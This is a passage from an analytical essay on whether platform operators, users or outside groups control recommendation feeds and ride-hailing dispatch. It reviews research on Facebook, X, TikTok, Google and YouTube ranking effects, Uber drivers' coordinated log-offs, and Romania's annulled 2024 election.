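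In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok in the United States. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture said it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data, and that Oracle would keep the algorithm secure in its cloud. In September 2025 Chinese officials had described the arrangement as a licence for the algorithm, under which ByteDance would still own the design.

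If training data matters more than code, the power to retrain the algorithm may matter more than owning the original. The new owners could also change what Americans see without intending to. A feed trained only on American data may drift from the old one, and outsiders would struggle to tell that drift from a decision by the owners. The sale gave the new operator the power to set the feed's objective, but the operator may understand that objective's effects no better than ByteDance did.

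### Choosing a weight and knowing what it will do

The main objection to the second answer is that a company can choose a weight without foreseeing its result. Much of the evidence comes from Facebook's own staff. When the company gave emojis five times the weight of a like, one employee warned that the feed might end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", and a colleague replied that this was possible, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to the Post's article, as quoted in Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*.

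According to Nieman Lab, an outside report in 2019 similarly found that the 2018 change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Hagey and Horwitz quote Facebook researchers who wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. Facebook had said it wanted more conversation between friends and family, but its formula counted comments, including those people wrote in anger.

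A study of X helps explain how that happens. Ziv Epstein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Bernstein of Stanford and their colleagues compared posts from the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. Users mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but they often replied to argue with posts that did not. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* reports the results. In the invented example, post B could have won because the user was twice as likely to argue with it.

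The case against the angry emoji is less clear than the headlines suggested. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the higher weight promoted far more affection than rage overall. That matters when judging the feed as a whole, but the weight applied to each post's own reactions, so a post that drew mostly anger got the same bonus per reaction as one that drew mostly love. The 2019 finding links angry reactions to bad posts but doesn't show how much further the extra weight spread them.

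Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had done significant research and tested various versions of the 2018 system before launch, according to a report carried by the Brazilian news site Canal Meio. This defence complicates the objection, because either the tests missed what staff found a year later or Facebook knew more in advance than the objection implies.

Those who think companies are in control argue that a company that learns of an effect and keeps the weight that caused it has made a choice, even if it did not foresee the effect. In April 2020 a Facebook team proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. The team's leader, Anna Stepanov, presented the finding and the proposal to Zuckerberg, who could approve the change. In a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it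 if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel describe a similar decision. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict the bad ones, and moved those down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened the app less often. After measuring both effects, the company adopted a weaker version that reduced use less.

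Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in its feed ranking to zero in September 2020, more than a year after its data scientists had begun to document the problem. A company may keep a weight because it is unsure what will replace the benefits, or because its teams disagree about the evidence, so the delay doesn't show that executives wanted angrier users. But Facebook kept the weight in force during that time, and users had no vote on it.

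Competition limits such choices less at Meta and X than at most companies. If Critch's argument about markets is right, a board might normally replace a chief executive who gave up engagement to rivals. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent, and Musk has controlled X since 2022. They may still dislike losing money, but ordinary shareholders cannot dismiss them for accepting the loss.

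The reply applies only to a company that has found out what its weights do. An operator that never studies their effects can keep every weight and truthfully say it didn't know. According to the Knight Institute, after Musk bought Twitter, the company fired its algorithmic transparency team and shut off most of the data that outside researchers had used to observe the platform. That left fewer people inside or outside the company who could have told Musk what the weights were doing.

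## The case that users, drivers and outside groups steer the results

The third answer starts from the fact that these algorithms depend on what users do. For example, giving weight to replies in a feed's ranking has no effect if nobody replies. On this view, a feed mostly reflects demand, much as a shop stocks what its customers buy. Drivers decide when to log on and which trips to take, and motorists can ignore the suggested route. If enough of them behave differently, the output changes even if nobody at the company changes the code.

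The weights X published in August include 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. In an invented example, Anna enjoys an argument and Ben doesn't. The model gives a political post a 0.02 probability of a like from either of them, but a 0.03 probability of a reply from Anna and only 0.005 from Ben. For a friend's holiday photo, it predicts a like at 0.2 and a reply at 0.005 for both. The photo scores 0.125 for each of them, while the political post scores 0.16 for Anna and 0.035 for Ben, so Anna sees the political post first and Ben sees the photo first. Their rankings differ only because of their past behaviour, though the company still decides how much each kind of behaviour counts.

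### What people choose when they search and watch

The third answer rests on what economists call revealed preference. If someone picks one thing when they could have had another, they probably prefer it, and their actions are better evidence of their preferences than their words. By this reasoning, a click or reply in a feed counts as a request for more of the same.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Google Search. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; published in Nature in 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues separated what people saw from what they chose. During the American election seasons of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved about 333,000 pages of their Google results. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which sites they visited in general. They scored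 each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

In 2018, the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were 0.062 apart in the news Google showed them, 0.106 apart in the results they clicked and 0.206 apart in all the news they visited. The gaps in 2020 were smaller but in the same order, at 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. Age and search terms explained much of the small difference in what Google showed them. Strong Republicans generally visited more unreliable news sites than strong Democrats, although Google had not shown them more. About 12% of participants made 90% of all visits to such sites.

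Search engines are a favourable case for user choice, though, because they show nothing until someone types a query, whereas a feed supplies posts that nobody asked for. Google's ranking decisions also partly explain the small gap in what people saw, since earlier audits had found that it tends to return mainstream national outlets whoever is searching. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that a result's position influenced people's choices more than whether they already knew the outlet. It also found that visits through Google brought news sites a more politically mixed audience. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the average variance among a site's visitors was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits.

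There is similar evidence about YouTube, which critics had long suspected of recommending increasingly extreme videos. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of a study of YouTube's recommendations. He thought that someone who followed them at random would probably see less radical content than people typically watch. If so, the additional radical content people watch is due to their own choices.

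In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the recommendations themselves. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they created rabbit holes and "filter bubbles", in which a system keeps offering people more of what they already agree with. Participants used a custom-built video site for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The altered recommendations had little effect on those views.

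However, it did change what people watched. The experiments are evidence that viewers don't readily adopt the opinions a recommender shows them, at least over one short session. But the third answer requires viewers to choose what to watch independently of the recommender, and the experiments don't support that.

### Whether clicks show what people want

Revealed preference works well when people know their options and choose with some care. Someone scrolling through a feed sees only the posts the system selected and may react to each in a second or two. A person can reply to a post because it is infuriating and still wish it hadn't appeared.

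*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. The study covered 806 American users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the roughly twenty tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each side.

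People may see angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts, so Milli and colleagues used the chronological tweets as a baseline to find what the ranking added. They measured the differences in standard deviations, which show how large a gap is relative to the usual spread of the ratings. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The engagement ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranking left readers feeling worse about the other side. They also felt more of every emotion the survey measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds for whether users come back.

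Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, and they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

The researchers built a third feed for each person by ranking the same tweets by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the person said they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. These tweets expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement feed.

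But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want could therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally scored tweets by putting those without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

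The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected by the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts might therefore find friendlier ones from the other side. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. According to Platformer, Twitter was boosting Musk's posts that same month, so the ranking may not have been typical even of Twitter.

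A defender of revealed preference can reply that surveys mislead too. People may tell a researcher that they want civil discussion because it sounds better, then spend the evening on quarrels. If they keep doing so, they presumably get something out of it. This is a fair point about the survey, but it doesn't make every kind of click good evidence of what people want. Epstein and colleagues found that people on X often reply in order to argue. A reply is therefore much weaker evidence than a like that someone wants more of a post, yet X gives it ten times the weight.

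No single survey captures how users' choices and the feed shape each other over time. People tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them, so even the chronological feed partly reflects past rankings, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. This makes it hard to separate the user's choices from the algorithm's after a few years on a platform.

### Logging off together

Some people influence these systems on purpose. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regain some autonomy from the software that manages them. They grouped the drivers' methods into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming the system. According to the University of Warwick, Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople.net. In one exchange, a driver told others, "Guys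 stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week.

Drivers who log off together exploit the way surge pricing measures supply. Suppose 30 drivers are waiting near a stadium when 12 people request rides, each trip pays $20, and the system assigns trips at random. With everyone online there is no shortage, and each driver has a 12 in 30 chance of a trip, worth $8 on average. If all 30 log off, the system registers requests but no available cars, and raises the pay by, say, $10 a trip. The drivers then log back on, and if the passengers accept the higher fare, each driver's chance is worth $12.

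The arrangement is fragile because each driver does best by staying online while the other 29 log off, which guarantees that driver a trip worth at least $20. Drivers who know each other and wait in the same place can probably keep such an agreement more easily than strangers on a forum, which may be why the best-known reports come from Reagan National Airport. In 2019, drivers there told the local TV station WJLA that they logged off shortly before flights landed and logged back on once the surge had risen.

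Drivers also used methods that needed no coordination. They phoned passengers to get information the app withheld, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*. The Warwick researchers found that some drivers accepted the first passenger on UberPOOL, Uber's shared-ride service, and then logged off, so they carried one passenger instead of several.

These accounts show that drivers understand the system well enough to exploit it, but not how often a log-off succeeds or how much drivers earn from it. Forums also probably attract drivers who exaggerate their success. The operator can also change the rules in response. In London, where Uber now sets fares and drivers' pay separately, a shortage that raises the fare doesn't necessarily raise the driver's pay by the same amount.

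### False traffic reports

Residents have tried something similar with navigation apps. In 2016 the Washington Post reported on Timothy Connor, who lived on a street in Takoma Park, Maryland, that had filled with diverted traffic. At rush hour he posted false reports of crashes and speed traps there on Waze, which Google owns, hoping it would send drivers elsewhere. Waze blocked him after about two weeks.

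A false report of a blocked street is fairly easy to catch when other drivers' phones are moving along that street at normal speed, but false speed data is harder to detect. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert publicised a stunt in which he pulled a handcart of 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps marked nearly empty streets as jammed. Few residents would go to that trouble every morning, and a successful diversion would only move the traffic to someone else's street.

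Organised groups can use the same method on feeds by coordinating accounts to make a post seem popular, as Romanian authorities alleged after the 2024 presidential vote. These groups are a small minority of participants, and they gain influence by giving the system false information about everyone else. An ordinary user whose feed fills with a manufactured trend has less control than before. The third answer therefore covers two quite different situations, since the output may reflect what most people do or be distorted by a few.

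### The right to switch the feed off

If users are in charge, they should at least be able to refuse the algorithm. In the European Union, TikTok has to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling (using records of a person's behaviour to select posts), but very few people seem to use it. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) puts the share at 0.2% of TikTok's users. The Hungarian daily bases its article on a POLITICO report and attributes the number to an unnamed official of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's announcement of the case the official was discussing, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, doesn't include the figure. Világgazdaság doesn't explain how it was calculated, so it is unclear whether the 0.2% leaves out people who tried the other feed and went back.

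Users may keep the personalised feed because they are content with it. Observers credit TikTok's popularity to its algorithm, according to Gulf News' *EU warns TikTok to revamp 'For You' feed over harmful algorithm risks*, and people who came for personalised videos have little reason to turn them off. Or users may keep the feed because it is the default. They have to find a setting to change it, and many may never have considered doing so.

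The Twitter results are weak evidence that contentment doesn't fully explain why so few TikTok users pick the alternative feed. Participants were close to indifferent between engagement-ranked and chronological tweets. If TikTok's users were equally indifferent and actively chose a feed, far more than one in 500 would pick the alternative. Either they like their personalised feed much more than Twitter's users liked theirs, which is possible on an app built around videos from strangers, or most of them have never chosen. A trial that asked new users to pick a feed when they signed up would help to show which is true. If the share picking the alternative stayed near 0.2%, contentment would be the better explanation.

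Even then, the number would be weak evidence of whether people approve of how TikTok personalises. When TikTok introduced the option in 2023, it said that users who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world. Someone might not want that feed and still want a personalised one that responded more to their instructions.

The European Commission's preliminary view, announced on 6 November 2026, is that TikTok's feed takes too little account of users' stated preferences. The algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports the Commission's finding that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed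 helps only briefly. Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The testing methods are secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't check the result.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). TikTok can still contest the evidence before the Commission decides.

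If the Commission is right, a user who lingers on a video about weight loss and then taps "not interested" sends conflicting signals, and TikTok has already decided which counts for more. That decision still applies to anyone who doesn't opt out of the personalised feed. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. This would give users more say than the opt-out does, though on Twitter the feed based on people's stated preferences also showed them less from their political opponents.

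## Do feeds change political views and elections?

People who say that feeds influence politics may mean that feeds change what users see, what they think, how they vote or who wins an election. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, though commentators often treat it as evidence for all four. Someone can see different posts and keep the same opinions, or change an opinion and vote as before, and a few thousand changed votes can change the winner only in a close election.

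### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics experiment on the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of these users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the other participants kept the usual algorithmic feed.

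The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, the untrustworthy share rose by more than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The share of content from sources with the user's own political leaning fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. The share from the opposing side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, and more came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. People also used both platforms less, and time on Facebook dropped by 21%, according to Eckles's *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023).

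But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, turnout, views on issues or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one.

Two related experiments on Facebook had no measurable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, which cut the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. The other reduced content from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. David Lazer of Northeastern University, who worked on the papers, concluded that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do", Fortune (2023) reported.

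These results rule out large effects on attitudes but not very small ones. In the reshares experiment, the data were compatible with effects on affective polarization from −0.005 to 0.030 standard deviations. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook and has received research funding from Meta, had predicted effects of 0.02 or less on every survey measure and expected the experiments to be too small to detect them reliably. In the unweighted results he used, the chronological feed did reduce people's knowledge of the news, by 0.035 standard deviations.

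The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds, so people given a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm. Ranking might also affect politics by rewarding angry posts, which would encourage people to write more of them. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiment could not capture this effect. The participants were also not typical users. In the reshares experiment, those who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than its average monthly American user.

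Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who assessed the project, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### A comparison that changed partway through

Facebook's emergency changes after the vote took effect in the middle of Guess and colleagues' experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes and say that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using separate data from Meta on views of news articles, they estimated that the share of those views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi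 and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of that gap.

As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, an algorithmic feed of the same length contained about 59. Without a 24% cut, it would have contained about 78, so the usual algorithm would have shown 22% less of this content than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less. This probably overcorrects, because the changes covered at most about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so the result is only an illustration.

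Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but don't think it is enough, because the ranking changed during the study. Their criticism also applies to the attitude results. If the emergency measures made the normal feed milder, an experiment that used it as the baseline could miss an effect that the feed has in ordinary months.

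### What ranking shows people

Twitter studied the political effects of its own ranking before Musk bought the company. When it introduced the algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, compared how far politicians' tweets reached in the two groups. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They did not measure users' opinions and could not say which part of the system caused the difference. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) criticizes later audits of X for also leaving the algorithm's inner workings unexplored.

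Ranking can also concentrate attention on a few accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from the same users at the same time. Influence was much more concentrated in the algorithmic feed, largely because of Musk, whose posts Twitter was reportedly boosting that month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate that, if everyone had a chronological feed, users would retweet slightly less on average and spread their retweets more evenly across the prominent accounts they already followed.

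Researchers disagree about whether Facebook's ranking separates liberals from conservatives. González-Bailón and colleagues, another team in the 2020 project, analyzed data on 208 million American users and found that the audiences for political news became more divided at each step from what people could have seen, to what the feed showed them, to what they clicked or shared. They attributed part of this to the algorithm. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputes this, arguing that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall. The chronological-feed experiment can better isolate the algorithm's effect. It found that ranking slightly raised the share of posts from both like-minded and opposing sources and reduced the share from sources in the middle.

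The answer can also depend on whether researchers measure the share of posts that are political or the number of political posts. Facebook's 2021 update was meant to make political and civic news less visible. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds that the political share of people's feeds changed immediately and substantially, while the number of political posts they saw changed by less than 1%.

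Evidence from TikTok is newer. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim and colleagues on systematic partisan skews in TikTok's content during the 2024 American elections. Such a skew is evidence about what users were shown, but it doesn't establish whether the content changed their views.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of whether it has changed people's opinions, because any change may already have happened and may last. In the summer of 2023, they tested the effects of switching X's algorithm on as well as off, without the company's involvement. The polling company YouGov recruited American users who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study.

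At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 for using it and returning for the final survey. Some people in each starting group therefore had to switch feeds while others kept the one they had, and the difference in outcomes between them is the effect of switching.

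| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

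Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the weight they gave to Republican-leaning priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. The share with a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, fell by 7.4 points. Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is small by the usual conventions, but an effect of that size should have been easy to detect in the Meta experiments. The individual estimates are uncertain, and the one for policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

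Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This part of the study had about three times as many people as the other, so an effect of the same size would have been easier to detect. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how polarized their feelings about the parties were.

The effect may have run in only one direction because the algorithm changes opinions fairly quickly and the change then lasts. The table is consistent with this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held views close to those of people who had been using it all along. On Zelensky the two groups were almost identical, at 40.9% and 41.0%. But these groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one.

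Gauthier and colleagues argue that this happens because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The share written by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose by only one percentage point. People who switch the algorithm on therefore see posts by activists they had never followed, and may follow some of them. Those activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

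The researchers checked this by looking at what participants would have seen with the algorithm off. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had never switched. There had been no difference before the experiment. This helps to explain why the effect lasts, but new follows may not account for the whole shift in opinion. Only about four more people in a hundred followed a conservative account, whereas about seven in a hundred changed their view of Zelensky, so some people were probably persuaded just by reading the posts.

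The same mechanism might explain why the Meta experiments found nothing, since their participants had already spent years with the algorithm. Facebook's algorithm also may not have favoured one side as X's did. Switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who have never had it would help distinguish these explanations, but such users are now hard to find.

The biggest weakness of the X study is that people had chosen their starting feed. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the data to remove such differences did not change the results. But people who choose the chronological setting may also want more control, which the survey didn't measure, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers also had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed. About 85% said they mostly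 had. The researchers could check those with the extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed.

The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Republicans and independents seem to have changed their views while Democrats hardly did, though the sample was too small to be sure. X has since replaced the ranking system that Gauthier and colleagues tested, and the new system's effect could differ in size or kind.

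### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

X's algorithm did not change affective polarization in that study, but a feed can if someone alters it for that purpose. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's "For You" feeds on X as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

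The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to other participants' feeds, while two control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

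People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States. The effects are less certain than that comparison suggests, because the confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second). The final survey came the day after the experiment, so the study can't show whether the change lasted. People were less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but that difference was no longer detectable in the final survey.

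One treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts and the other added only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. A few extra hostile posts may do as much harm as removing nearly all of them does good, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment fits with the null result of Gauthier and colleagues. Switching on X's algorithm changes many things at once, and the largest increase was in posts from entertainment accounts, which rose from 42% to 52% of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts. They showed that these posts affect how people feel about the other party, but not that X's overall mix of posts makes people dislike that party more than a chronological feed would.

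The experiment also suggests that an operator could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Time on the site, posting, replies, likes and reshares did not differ significantly between the treated users and their control groups. But the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. Users shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. If those differences are real, they are large enough to matter to a company trying to increase engagement.

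### From opinions to votes

Neither of the X experiments measured votes. The first took place more than a year before a presidential election, and the second ended months before one.

The best evidence that a platform can affect voting comes from a test of messages, not feed ranking. During the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook took part in an experiment that randomly varied which of 61 million users saw messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that about 60,000 more people voted because they saw a message, and another 280,000 because a close friend did. That is about one extra voter for every 180 users. The researchers matched some users to public voting records instead of relying on what people said. But the experiment measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for, and extra turnout helps a candidate only if the additional voters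 lean one way.

In another part of Meta's 2020 project, researchers paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivation reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even a firmer result would be weak evidence about algorithms, because someone who leaves Facebook loses its groups, advertisements and friends' posts as well as its ranking.

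Whether a feed changes the winner also depends on how many voters use it and how close the contest is. In a two-candidate election with ten million voters, for example, two million might use a particular feed. If the feed persuades 2% of those users to switch from candidate A to candidate B, 40,000 people change sides and the gap between the candidates moves by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. That would change the result if A would otherwise have won by half a point, but not if A would have won by five.

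The 2% in that example does not come from any experiment on ranking. Converting the shift on X into votes would require a further assumption about how often people who change their view of Zelensky or immigration also change their vote. Such vote changes could be rare, since party identification did not change.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, partly because of allegations about a social feed. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had come first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote, although most polls had put him in single digits. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing.

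Intelligence reports declassified by the president that week alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in support of Georgescu in the last two weeks of the campaign. They described payments to people who promoted him in videos without labelling the videos as political advertising. The reports compared the operation to the methods of a foreign state, and Romanian officials pointed to Russia, which denied involvement. Some of the activity may have come from within Romania. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said someone had hijacked the campaign.

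If the reports are right, Georgescu's supporters got him more exposure than ordinary interest in his videos would have. The reports don't establish how many people voted for him as a result. The court based its decision on the fairness of the campaign, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, and did not rely on an estimate of votes gained. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone.

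The May 2025 rerun is some evidence that Georgescu's support had causes beyond the suspected accounts. The authorities had barred him from standing, but another far-right candidate, George Simion, took about 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Many Romanians evidently wanted a far-right candidate. The accounts may still have helped make Georgescu the one those voters chose in November, and the rerun result can't confirm that or rule it out.

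On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case is about whether TikTok did enough to limit risks to elections, including risks from coordinated manipulation of its recommendations and from its handling of paid political content. A year later the Commission had not published a finding. Its preliminary findings of November 2026 on the "For You" feed are about harmful videos, not elections. If the Commission does find against TikTok over elections, it will mean that the company's precautions were inadequate, not that its feed decided the vote.

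### What this means for control

Operators have a great deal of control over what users see. X's ranking more than halved the share of posts from news organisations, and Facebook could alter the mix of news in the middle of an election dispute. The evidence that operators control users' opinions is thinner and comes mainly from one platform. Even when a feed does affect opinions, the operator may not have intended it.

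Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the shift on X was probably a by-product. In his comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. Twitter's ranking already favoured the right before Musk took over, which supports his view. If he is right, X controlled the algorithm's objective but did not foresee its political effect, which fits the view that nobody is fully in control. The experiment can't show whether the tilt was deliberate, because users would see the same posts either way. But since the study came out in February 2026, X can no longer say that it had no warning of the effect.

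Users decided whom to follow, and those already open to conservative arguments seem to have moved the most. But the algorithm chose which unfamiliar accounts to show them, and people are not very good at noticing changes to their feeds. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

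The X results also weaken the case for using an off switch to give users control, because someone who turns off the algorithm after using it for a few years still follows the accounts it led them to.

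## Does dispatch direct what drivers do?

Ride-hailing drivers, too, can choose when to be online, but they lose income by logging off. They can also refuse trips. While they are online, the operator decides which trips to offer each driver, what each trip pays and what to tell the driver before they accept. Whether that amounts to directing their work depends on how much it changes what they do.

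### Matching cars and riders

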